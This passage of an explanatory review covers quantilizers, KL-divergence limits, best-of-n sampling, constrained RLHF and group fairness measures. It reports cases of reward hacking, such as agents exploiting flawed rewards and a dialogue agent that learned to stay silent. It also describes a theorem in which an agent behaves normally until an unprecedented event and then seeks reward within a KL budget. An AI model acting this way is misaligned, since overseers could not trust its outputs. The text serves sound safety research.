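A limit on each choice can completely fail to prevent harm from the sequence of choices, as a stock-trading example shows. Every minute, a system buys or sells one share, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. Suppose the system chooses its trades so that the file contains the code of a dangerous AI. It makes each trade with certainty instead of with probability one half, so no trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. If the total harm were the sum of the harm from each trade, it could at most double. But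 here the harm comes from the whole sequence, which the base distribution would produce with a probability of only one in 2 to the power of a million.

A system that quantilized each trade independently probably would not write such a program. The example challenges the assumption that costs add up across choices, which someone must justify before applying the bound to one choice at a time. Quantilizing the whole plan avoids this assumption but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans and a way to score them.

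For tasks with many steps, one compromise is to assume that harm depends on which situations the agent visits, not on their order. The cap then limits how often the agent is in each situation, relative to the base policy. A computer can find the best policy for this version in a reasonable time if it has a full model of the task. The stock-trading case breaks this assumption too, unless the description of each situation includes the file's contents.

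### When the guarantee holds

Carey examines what the designer must assume about the missing part of the objective. The agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which it can observe, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution. They are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k, meaning the demonstrators don't often do the harmful things the designer forgot to list. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

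If the implicit reward never exceeds some value c, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

This follows from applying the 1/q bound to the shortfall c − I, which is never negative. When c is zero, hidden effects can only do harm, and the guarantee becomes the average score minus k/q, as in the table. In this case, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy, although the best q may be 1.

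If the implicit reward has a lower limit of −c but no upper limit, a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is the wrong choice. A maximizer can lose at most c, and an imitator, which copies the demonstrations, can lose at most k on average. No other strategy has a better guarantee than the better of these two.

If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose people take two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of a million and the other with a hidden harm of a million. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the harmful action has the higher visible score, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it, and the benefit no longer offsets the harm. MIRI mentions the same weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

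Quantilization therefore suits tasks where the score captures most of the possible benefit and the main worry is side effects. It suits open-ended tasks less well, because a person's ordinary actions there can have large unforeseen benefits as well as harms.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a reward that differed from the one used to judge it.

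- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the agent's reward was its position to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to keep moving forward, but the agent's reward was how far it leaned at the ankle. The reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the agent's reward was the game score, but the true reward included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reinforcement learner trapped it there.

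To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained networks to copy the top fraction. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations, which numbered 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on true reward in all three tasks. In Hopper, a 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too broad.

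The theory would have predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only task whose hidden reward had an upper limit. A simpler explanation for the success in Hopper is that people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking by the flawed reward picked out good demonstrations. The guarantee also assumes an exact quantilizer, but these networks learned from limited samples. The top 1% of demonstrations is only about 38 runs in Hopper and about four in Video Pinball.

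In an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that observe a falsely high reward in a few corrupt states. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and enough states have high rewards, this agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step, out of a possible 1. The standard agents they analyzed could lose nearly all of the possible reward.

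They also tested quantilizing agents on a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile that appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. When four good tiles each gave a reward of 0.9, the quantilizing agents earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, while a standard learning agent earned 0.009. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents' average fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, because the corrupt tile then made up a large share of the tiles that appeared to give high reward.

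The study also shows that random choice helps only if the agent chooses from the right set of options. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks randomly among the actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks randomly between the two states will end up there half the time.

### Objections to quantilization

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is human behavior. The base distribution only has to cause little harm on average, but that average must be very low if the possible harm is great. If people cause a disaster in one decision in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in 10,000 decisions. Estimating so small a rate takes a great deal of data, and records of human behavior contain little about situations that people have never faced.

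Another concern is that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that the bound covers this action like any other, so if people would rarely delegate a decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true, since programmers write optimization software every day and a base distribution drawn from their work might make delegation fairly common.

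A third objection is that a quantilizer is almost the same thing as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 this is about 6.6 bits, enough to choose among 100 options. Critics who think that restricting an AI's output is an inadequate safeguard can conclude that quantilization is inadequate too. The argument works in both directions:

- Draw a long numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 100 will be in the top 1%, so the first of these will probably have a number in the low hundreds at most. An optimizer can specify it in about seven bits, plus a small constant, and so do roughly as well as a 0.01-quantilizer.
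- Suppose an optimizer can output only n bits. If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a base probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q near that value will do at least as well.

This comparison is about scores, not harm. It also requires a base distribution that gives substantial probability to every strategy with a short description, and the distribution of human behavior doesn't do that. An order to start a disaster can be very short. A bounded optimizer will send it every time if it scores highest, whereas a quantilizer will send it with at most 1/q times the probability that a person would. The argument does show that log₂(1/q) is a fair measure of how much optimization a quantilizer performs.

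The most practical objection is the loss of performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that conservative optimization will have a "significant performance cost" because it restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, and that the approach is unlikely to be worth this loss. It adds that researchers may be able to improve on the purest forms of conservative optimization while keeping the safety benefits.

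The size of the loss depends on how rare the good actions are. In the example with 1,000 actions, the 0.1-quantilizer gives up only 5% of the maximum score. But if one action in a million solves a hard problem, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it only one time in 10,000. The cap that keeps rare disastrous actions unlikely applies equally to rare brilliant ones.

### Limits on KL divergence

Developers of language models more often limit the KL divergence between the trained model and a base model. KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/p(a)) over actions drawn from the new policy π, where p is the base distribution. Ignoring any action that straddles the cut-off, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q). For q = 0.1, that is 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

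The converse doesn't hold, because a limit on the average ratio allows a few ratios to be very large. In the example with 1,000 actions, a policy that stays within 2.3 nats can take the catastrophic action about 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

Under a KL limit, how often the policy with the best average score takes a catastrophic action depends on the size of the scores. That policy multiplies each base probability by e^(λr), where r is the score and λ sets the strength of optimization. With scores from 1 to 1,000, it takes the catastrophic action a little under 3% of the time. If an error gave that action a score of a billion, it would do so about 43% of the time. The quantilizer would take the action 1% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

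A KL limit does share one property with the 1/q bound. If an action is impossible under the base policy, it remains impossible under any policy with a finite divergence from the base policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can disappear when the base policy is a learned imitation of people. Training keeps the people's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL limit keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small, but neither controls the agent's divergence from the people. If people never take some action but the imitator gives it a small probability, the agent can take it with the same probability without adding to its divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

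Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors those with short programs. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the behavior seen so far, and some simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can. This takes only a limited number of extra bits, Δ.
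3. Because the event has never happened, the data can't tell the two programs apart. The imitator must keep giving the second one at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behavior at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits.

The cost doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data, though more data does make the simplest unprecedented event more complex, extremely slowly. The 1/q bound has a similar weakness, since a quantilizer that uses a learned imitator limits harm to 1/q times the harm the imitator would cause, not the harm people would cause.

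Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The open language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also wrote the student's part. They limited the agent's total divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

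With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which the base model predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. An automated judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

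A divergence of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the model of that behavior. They also found that longer conversations under the same total allowance had at least as large a share of empty replies, and they advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. An allowance of 20 nats sounds strict when stated as less than 0.08 per token.

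The experiment supports only part of the theory. Empty replies scored well because of a quirk in the reward, not because reward-seeking strategies are simple in general. The researchers also acknowledge that the models were too weak to show the full predicted failure.

They propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of human behavior that remains plausible. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model.

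Changing the measure of distance can allow more harm. Under a limit on total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-scoring behavior, even if the base policy is perfect. In the example, a limit of 0.1 would let the agent take the catastrophic action about 10% of the time.

### Best-of-n selection in language models

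Best-of-n selection is the closest relative of quantilization in everyday use. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a particular answer in n attempts is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, as does any other method that picks one of n independent draws.

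With the 1,000 actions and n = 10, best-of-n takes the catastrophic action just under 1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the 0.1-quantilizer. Its average score is about 910, compared with the quantilizer's 950, as the optimality proof suggests. Best-of-n is easy to run because it needs only samples and scores, but with n = 1,000 it takes the catastrophic action about 63% of the time.

The divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) takes this bound from earlier work.

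More samples eventually make the answers worse if the reward model overrates some of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the number of samples n grows, the average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. It can rise and then fall, the usual form of reward hacking, or fall from the start.

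Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson are softer versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks among the n answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers more weight. Depending on how strongly the weights favor high scores, it ranges from sampling from the base model to ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and picks the best. It closely approximates the ideal policy under a KL limit, which takes too much computation to find directly for a language model.

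One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model deliberately made wrong about only the top 5% of them. From about 50 samples upward, a well-tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning requires some measurements of true quality, for example from a more expensive judge. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting ignored it and sampled from the base model.

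*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how far quality can fall under best-of-n sampling. When a small Llama model solved grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they penalize all unusual answers equally, including good ones. They instead adjust each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual and its score unreliable. Subtracting this error from the score raised peak accuracy on the math problems to 82.6% and left accuracy at 81.1% with 512 samples. On the harder tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% unless the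 system ignored the reward model and selected by typicality alone.

These results support correcting individual scores when the aim is average accuracy. A learned penalty can't replace the cap, though, because it gives no guarantee about harms that its training data didn't reveal. The two methods also work together. Yu and colleagues still choose one of 512 draws, so no answer becomes more than 512 times as likely as under the base model.

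Neither a cap nor a small divergence helps much if the base model often makes the mistake that the reward model overrates. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, with base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the base distribution averages 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates the two rarest outputs. As n grows, best-of-n raises the average to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.1. By the same figures, a 0.2-quantilizer would reach 0.79. In the other version, the scorer gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n makes the average worse from the second sample on, and a 0.5-quantilizer returns the worthless output every time, even though it can at most double any probability.

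## How is a language model trained to meet a constraint on its outputs as a whole?

Training updates a language model using individual examples or scores for individual answers. A requirement such as "half of the biographies are about women" can't be used to judge a single biography, so the developer has to convert it into a signal that can guide each update. One way is to calculate the distribution the model should have and train the model to match it. Another is to measure the model's behavior during training and adjust a penalty until the behavior is within the limit.

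### Calculating the target distribution

Khalifa and colleagues introduced the first approach in 2020 under the name Generation with Distributional Control. Let a(x) be the probability that the base model writes the text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if x is a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. The requirement is a moment constraint, which fixes the average of a feature:

E_p[φ(x)] = 0.5.

Many distributions p satisfy this, including one that alternates between the same two biographies forever. The method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, in order to keep the base model's fluency and variety. That distribution always has an exponential form,

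p(x) ∝ a(x) e^(λφ(x)),

where λ is a weight and the symbol ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

In the experiments, 7.4% of the base model's biographies were about women, which is odds of 0.074/0.926, or about 0.08. A 50% share is odds of 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of about 12.5. This factor equals e^λ, so λ is about 2.53. Rescaling makes each biography of a woman about 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography about 0.54 times as likely.

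This is the closest distribution because the constraint only fixes how much probability each of the two groups gets. The formula leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, since altering them would add divergence without helping to meet the constraint. The divergence is about 0.65 nats. No text becomes more than 6.8 times as likely, so the ideal distribution has the same cap on unforeseen harm as a quantilizer with q of about 0.15.

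When there are several features, each has its own weight, and the exponent is the sum of the weighted features. If every output must have a feature, its weight tends to infinity, and the target becomes the base model restricted to texts that have that feature.

The method has two stages:

1. Solve for the weights. The developer samples texts from the base model, weights each one by e^(λφ(x)), and adjusts λ until the weighted averages are close to the targets.
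2. Train a model to approximate the target. This is necessary because the formula scores finished texts and can't write one word by word. The developer draws texts from a proposal model, at first the base model, and raises the probability of each in proportion to how strongly the target favors it relative to the proposal. Whenever the new model gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it becomes the proposal.

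The table gives the results for a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. The last four experiments combined a rule about the profession with a rate for women.

| Experiment | Feature | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four rates at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
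| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Rule and rate | Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 31.9% | 50% |
| Rule and rate | Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 36.6% | 50% |
| Rule and rate | Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 37.7% | 50% |
| Rule and rate | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

Every rate moved in the right direction, but all the increases fell short of their targets. Part of the gap may come from the first stage, which stopped once the squared error was below 0.01. For a single feature, this threshold allows a calculated target as low as 40%. The second stage also has little to learn from when the feature is rare. Raising science from 1.5% to 40% means multiplying its odds by about 44, and the model got only halfway to the target.

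A quarter of the outputs in the science experiment broke a rule meant to hold for every output. A filter could discard them, but this might change the share of women among the rest, so the developer would have to measure that share again.

The method did preserve variety. By contrast, in a separate test that required very positive text, a standard reward method with a KL penalty produced the same sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. The sentence met the requirement by thanking readers for supporting journalism.

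### Newer methods for setting a rate

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) introduces two successors. The first, CGM-reward, also calculates the weights, but treats λφ(x) as an ordinary reward and adds a KL penalty for departing from the base model. In the biography example, a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman makes 50% the single best rate. This works because the KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, whereas a fixed reward alone can't normally single out such a rate. Each further percentage point adds more to the penalty than the last, and at 50% the added penalty equals the added reward.

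The second method, CGM-relax, minimizes the squared distance between the model's averages and their targets, plus a small multiple of the KL divergence, without calculating weights. In simulations, it handled up to 1,000 constraints at once, while CGM-reward usually failed above about 30 because no weighting of the sampled outputs could meet all the targets.

Smith and colleagues compared CGM-relax and CGM-reward with the 2020 method on Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that wrote children's stories about characters with a given profession. Only 18% of its stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. They scored each story 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if the gender was unclear, and set a target average of zero for each profession. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as the 2020 method, but it moved further from the base model. At an equal distance from the base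 model, CGM-reward was only slightly better than the 2020 method. Of six professions not covered in training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced, so a developer can't assume that a rate will hold for new prompts.

Rare behavior remains difficult to constrain, and many safety failures occur less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of progressively rarer outcomes, using 100 samples per update. Both methods removed 80–90% of the error when the outcome's initial probability was 1%, and about half when it was 0.1%. At 0.1%, nine in ten batches contain no example of the outcome.

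*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) generalizes the second stage of the 2020 method and applies it to reasoning models. Its target includes only answers that pass a check, and the developer can choose how to measure the model's distance from that target. The original measure heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to any part of the target, which preserves variety but results in more wrong answers. Other measures result in fewer wrong answers, but the model then concentrates on fewer kinds of correct answer.

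### Matching the answers of a population

Sometimes the target is a whole distribution instead of a single rate. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people support a policy, 30% oppose it and 10% are unsure. A model that always answers "support" has the best chance of matching a randomly chosen respondent, but it never gives the answers of the other 40%. A model that simulates the public should give all three answers in those proportions.

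Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on targets of this kind in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. For each of 39 occupations in Britain and the United States, the target was either the real split between men and women or an even one. Their method adds a special token for each category, and the model generates one of these tokens before its answer. One part of the training matches the tokens' probabilities to the target, and another teaches the model to write an answer that fits the token.

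They ran each occupation 100 times and measured the average gap between the actual and target shares. These are the results for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and an even target for British occupations:

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.308 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.331 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions | 0.080 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.500 |
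| Special tokens | 0.046 |

A gap of 0.5 means the model gave every occupation a single gender. An even model would have a gap of about 0.04 by chance in batches of 100, so the special tokens came close to the best possible score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did worse than no training. DPO pushes a model toward one best answer, which is wrong when the goal is a spread of answers.

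The success was limited to short answers. When the models wrote stories about a day in someone's working life, no method controlled gender reliably. For American occupations with an even target, the Qwen model's gap was 0.38 both before and after training. The special tokens did improve control of whether the stories were positive, negative or neutral. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in longer texts the model's existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override.

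If the categories and their shares are known in advance, an operator can use a random number generator to pick a category for each output and name that category in the prompt. This gives the right proportions without training, as long as the model follows the instruction. Training is more useful when the operator can't add this step.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from whatever distribution they state. It distinguishes this from restoring variety in general, since a model can give varied answers in the wrong proportions. It also describes GAPO, a 2025 method in which an answer's reward depends on the rest of the batch. The reward is 1 plus an even share minus the answer's actual share of the batch. With four valid answers, an even share is 25%, so an answer that makes up 70% of the batch earns 0.55 and one that makes up 5% earns 1.20. This encourages rarer answers until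 the shares are even. Giving each answer a fixed score could not do this reliably.

These methods don't determine what the target should be. Jiang and colleagues note that real statistics are essential in some applications, such as medical diagnosis, but that copying them can reinforce existing inequalities.

### Limits on average cost

Safety requirements more often set a limit than a target, and the developer wants the best performance within it. Constrained reinforcement learning is designed for this. It uses a reward r, a cost c with a limit d, and a multiplier λ that is never negative, and it trains the model to maximize

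E[r] − λ(E[c] − d).

The trainer adjusts λ during training, raising it whenever the average cost is over the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent does much the same while it operates.

Safe RLHF applied this to language models in 2023. It learns the reward from human judgments of helpfulness and the cost from separate human judgments of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as updating the model and λ together, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

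Suppose a base model gives risky answers half the time. A risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe answer has 0 for both. The limit on average cost is 0.1, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy gives risky answers 73% of the time when λ is 0 and 27% of the time when λ is 2. λ stops rising at about 3.2, where the best policy gives risky answers 10% of the time. Because of the KL penalty, no other policy is equally good at that λ, so the developer can deploy the model without adjusting λ further. But the average cost stays at the limit only if users send a mix of prompts similar to the one in training.

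*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the limit on average cost as a relaxation of a stricter limit on the cost of every possible response. The stricter limit is hard to solve for with neural networks. Safe RLHF takes a lot of computation because it involves training a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the language model by trading off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

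Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for this. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains the model to keep the average cost, plus a margin for sampling error, within the limit. It then uses prompts set aside from training to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

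The confidence level applies to the average harm score and doesn't limit how many answers are harmful. The standard version of the test also assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a harm score of 1,000 and the others score almost zero. The true average is about 1, but more than a third of test samples of 1,000 answers will include no severe answer. The model then easily passes a test with a limit of 0.15, even if the test is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. HC-RLHF can instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires a known maximum score.

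### Limits on the tail and on the failure rate

Training for a tail constraint is harder than training for an average, because whether an answer belongs to the worst 1% depends on all the other answers. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) presents a general training method for goals that aren't averages of separate scores, including tail averages and diversity.

RAD, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and compares them, rank by rank, with the sorted costs of a reference model's answers. At each rank, the method records how far the new model's cost is below the reference model's, or zero if it is higher. The weighted average of these gaps must reach a set minimum. Giving weight only to the highest costs makes this a constraint on the tail of the distribution.

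The method counts only improvements, so the constraint can be met even when the new model is worse in some cases. If the reference model's cost is always 10, and the new model's cost is 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%, the average gap with equal weights is 9.9. But the new model's average cost is still 10, and its worst cost is 100 times the reference model's. The proof that RAD lowers the chosen risk measure therefore has to assume that the new model is no worse at any rank. Chittepu and colleagues report that training typically comes close to meeting this assumption.

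One test of RAD used a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Before this training, 55% of the model's answers were safe. Safe RLHF raised the figure to 93%, and RAD with tail weighting raised it to 97%. RAD with equal weights reached only 92%, which suggests that the gain came from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. However, the tail-weighted model had a higher average cost and was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model.

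This test used the cost model from training as its judge. On a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the tail-weighted model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to prevent fine-tuning on a new task from undoing a model's safety training. They take 5,000 prompts with approved answers and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each answer. The constraint allows at most 5% of the answers to have a drop of more than 0.1. They prove that limiting the average drop doesn't guarantee this. For example, the average drop is only 0.02 if 10% of the answers drop by 0.2 each and the rest don't change.

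A count of failures gives training no direction, because it doesn't change at all until an answer crosses the threshold. They therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller,

max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0),

where Δ is the loss for one answer, τ is the threshold and β sets the slope. With their settings, τ = 0.1 and β = 10, this simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). Keeping its average below 5% is the same as keeping the average loss below 0.005, with any gains counted as zero. The constraint used in training is therefore itself a limit on an average, but one strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint. It can be much stricter than the chance constraint requires. If one answer in 100 loses 1 and the rest lose nothing, only 1% are over the threshold, but the average of 0.01 is twice what the training allows.

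At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would raise the constrained average too fast and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. It does this instead of using a multiplier that reacts to violations. The guarantee assumes exact measurements, but training uses estimates from small batches.

In the main experiments, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on two tasks.

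| Task | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | None | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| | Ordinary | 54.6% | 97.3% |
| | Constrained | 34.0% | 95.7% |
| School math | None | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| | Ordinary | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| | Constrained | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harmful answers near their starting level. It reduced performance slightly on the sentiment task but greatly in math. The 5% limit protects the approved answers on a fixed list. A model can keep those answers probable while writing harmful answers to other prompts, so the limit doesn't mean that only 5% of answers are harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the constraint doesn't cover the model's own outputs and suggest extending it to them.

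### Limits on almost every input

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on averages are the wrong form for many requirements, because a model can meet them while failing systematically for certain users or situations. Having several limits can make this worse. Suppose half of a bank's customers write in English and half in Spanish, and its assistant's average scores for factual errors and for privacy breaches must each be at most 1. If the assistant scores 2 for errors and 0 for privacy breaches in English, and the reverse in Spanish, it meets both limits on average, but each group gets service that exceeds one of them.

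A chance constraint has a similar weakness, since all the permitted failures can fall on one small group. Boero and colleagues instead require the limit to hold with probability 1 over the inputs. For a language model, they suggest requiring the probability of a correct response to be at least c on almost every prompt. This constrains the distribution of responses to each prompt, but like a rule, it applies to each prompt separately.

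Training covers only a finite sample of inputs, which makes it hard to learn a limit that must hold for every input. Boero and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that must choose a number as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value that can occur. Values can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the right choice is 0, but the learner can only go by the smallest value it has seen. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001. If the chance of a value below x shrinks like e^(−1/x), the smallest of 1,000 is about 0.14, and the smallest of a million is still about 0.07. Ordinary averages are easy to estimate in both cases, but a limit that must hold for every input can be arbitrarily slow to learn.

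The method gives each training example its own multiplier. An example needs a large multiplier if its limit strongly affects the best solution but similar inputs are rare. If the multipliers have an upper bound, estimating the best achievable value is provably about as easy as ordinary learning from averages. For neural networks, the performance guarantee includes an extra error that more data doesn't remove, although a more flexible network reduces it.

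Even then, the model is only guaranteed to stay within the limit on a new input with probability at least 1 − ε. Training on a finite sample therefore turns a requirement on every input into a chance constraint, which lets the model exceed the limit with probability up to ε, and ε shrinks as the sample grows. If the multipliers aren't bounded, the developer can cap them, which in effect lets the model exceed the limit on a few examples for a fixed penalty.

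The experiment used a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the training problems came from a collection called MBPP, and far fewer from another called HumanEval. Boero and colleagues set the same limit on the prediction loss for every example. Compared with ordinary training, the version with capped multipliers raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, mostly because the classifier became less confident in predictions that were still correct.

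This supports the claim that limits on individual inputs can help an underrepresented group with little harm to the majority. It is weaker evidence about language models because, unlike a classifier, a language model can give different answers to the same input.

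## How do fairness requirements govern patterns of decisions?

A group fairness constraint can apply to several rates. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the bank knows which applicants would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 20 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 5 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 5 |
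| Would default, refused | 40 | 70 |

### Three measures of group fairness

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The bank approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it fails.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same rate among people who would default. The bank approves 80% of those who would repay in both groups, but it approves 20% of would-be defaulters in group A and 6.7% in group B, so it violates equalized odds. It satisfies equal opportunity, a weaker requirement that compares approval rates only among people who would repay.

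Calibration applies to scores. If a model gives some applicants an 80% chance of repaying, then 80% of them should repay in each group. If the bank's model gave that score to everyone it approved, the score would be accurate in both groups, because 40 of 50 approved applicants would repay in one and 20 of 25 in the other. For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent is equal precision, which means the same share of approved applicants repay in each group.

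In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) use a similar loan example to define demographic parity and equal opportunity. They point out that researchers usually assume the bank learns whether every applicant would have repaid. Real lenders rarely learn this about applicants they refuse, so they can compute approval rates and precision from their own records, but not equalized odds.

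No single decision violates any of these measures. For example, the bank refused five people in group B who would have repaid. Each refusal is a mistake, but the bank could make it and still satisfy demographic parity by approving only 25 people in group A, or equalized odds by approving ten more people in group B who would default. The score above is calibrated even with these refusals.

### Individual fairness

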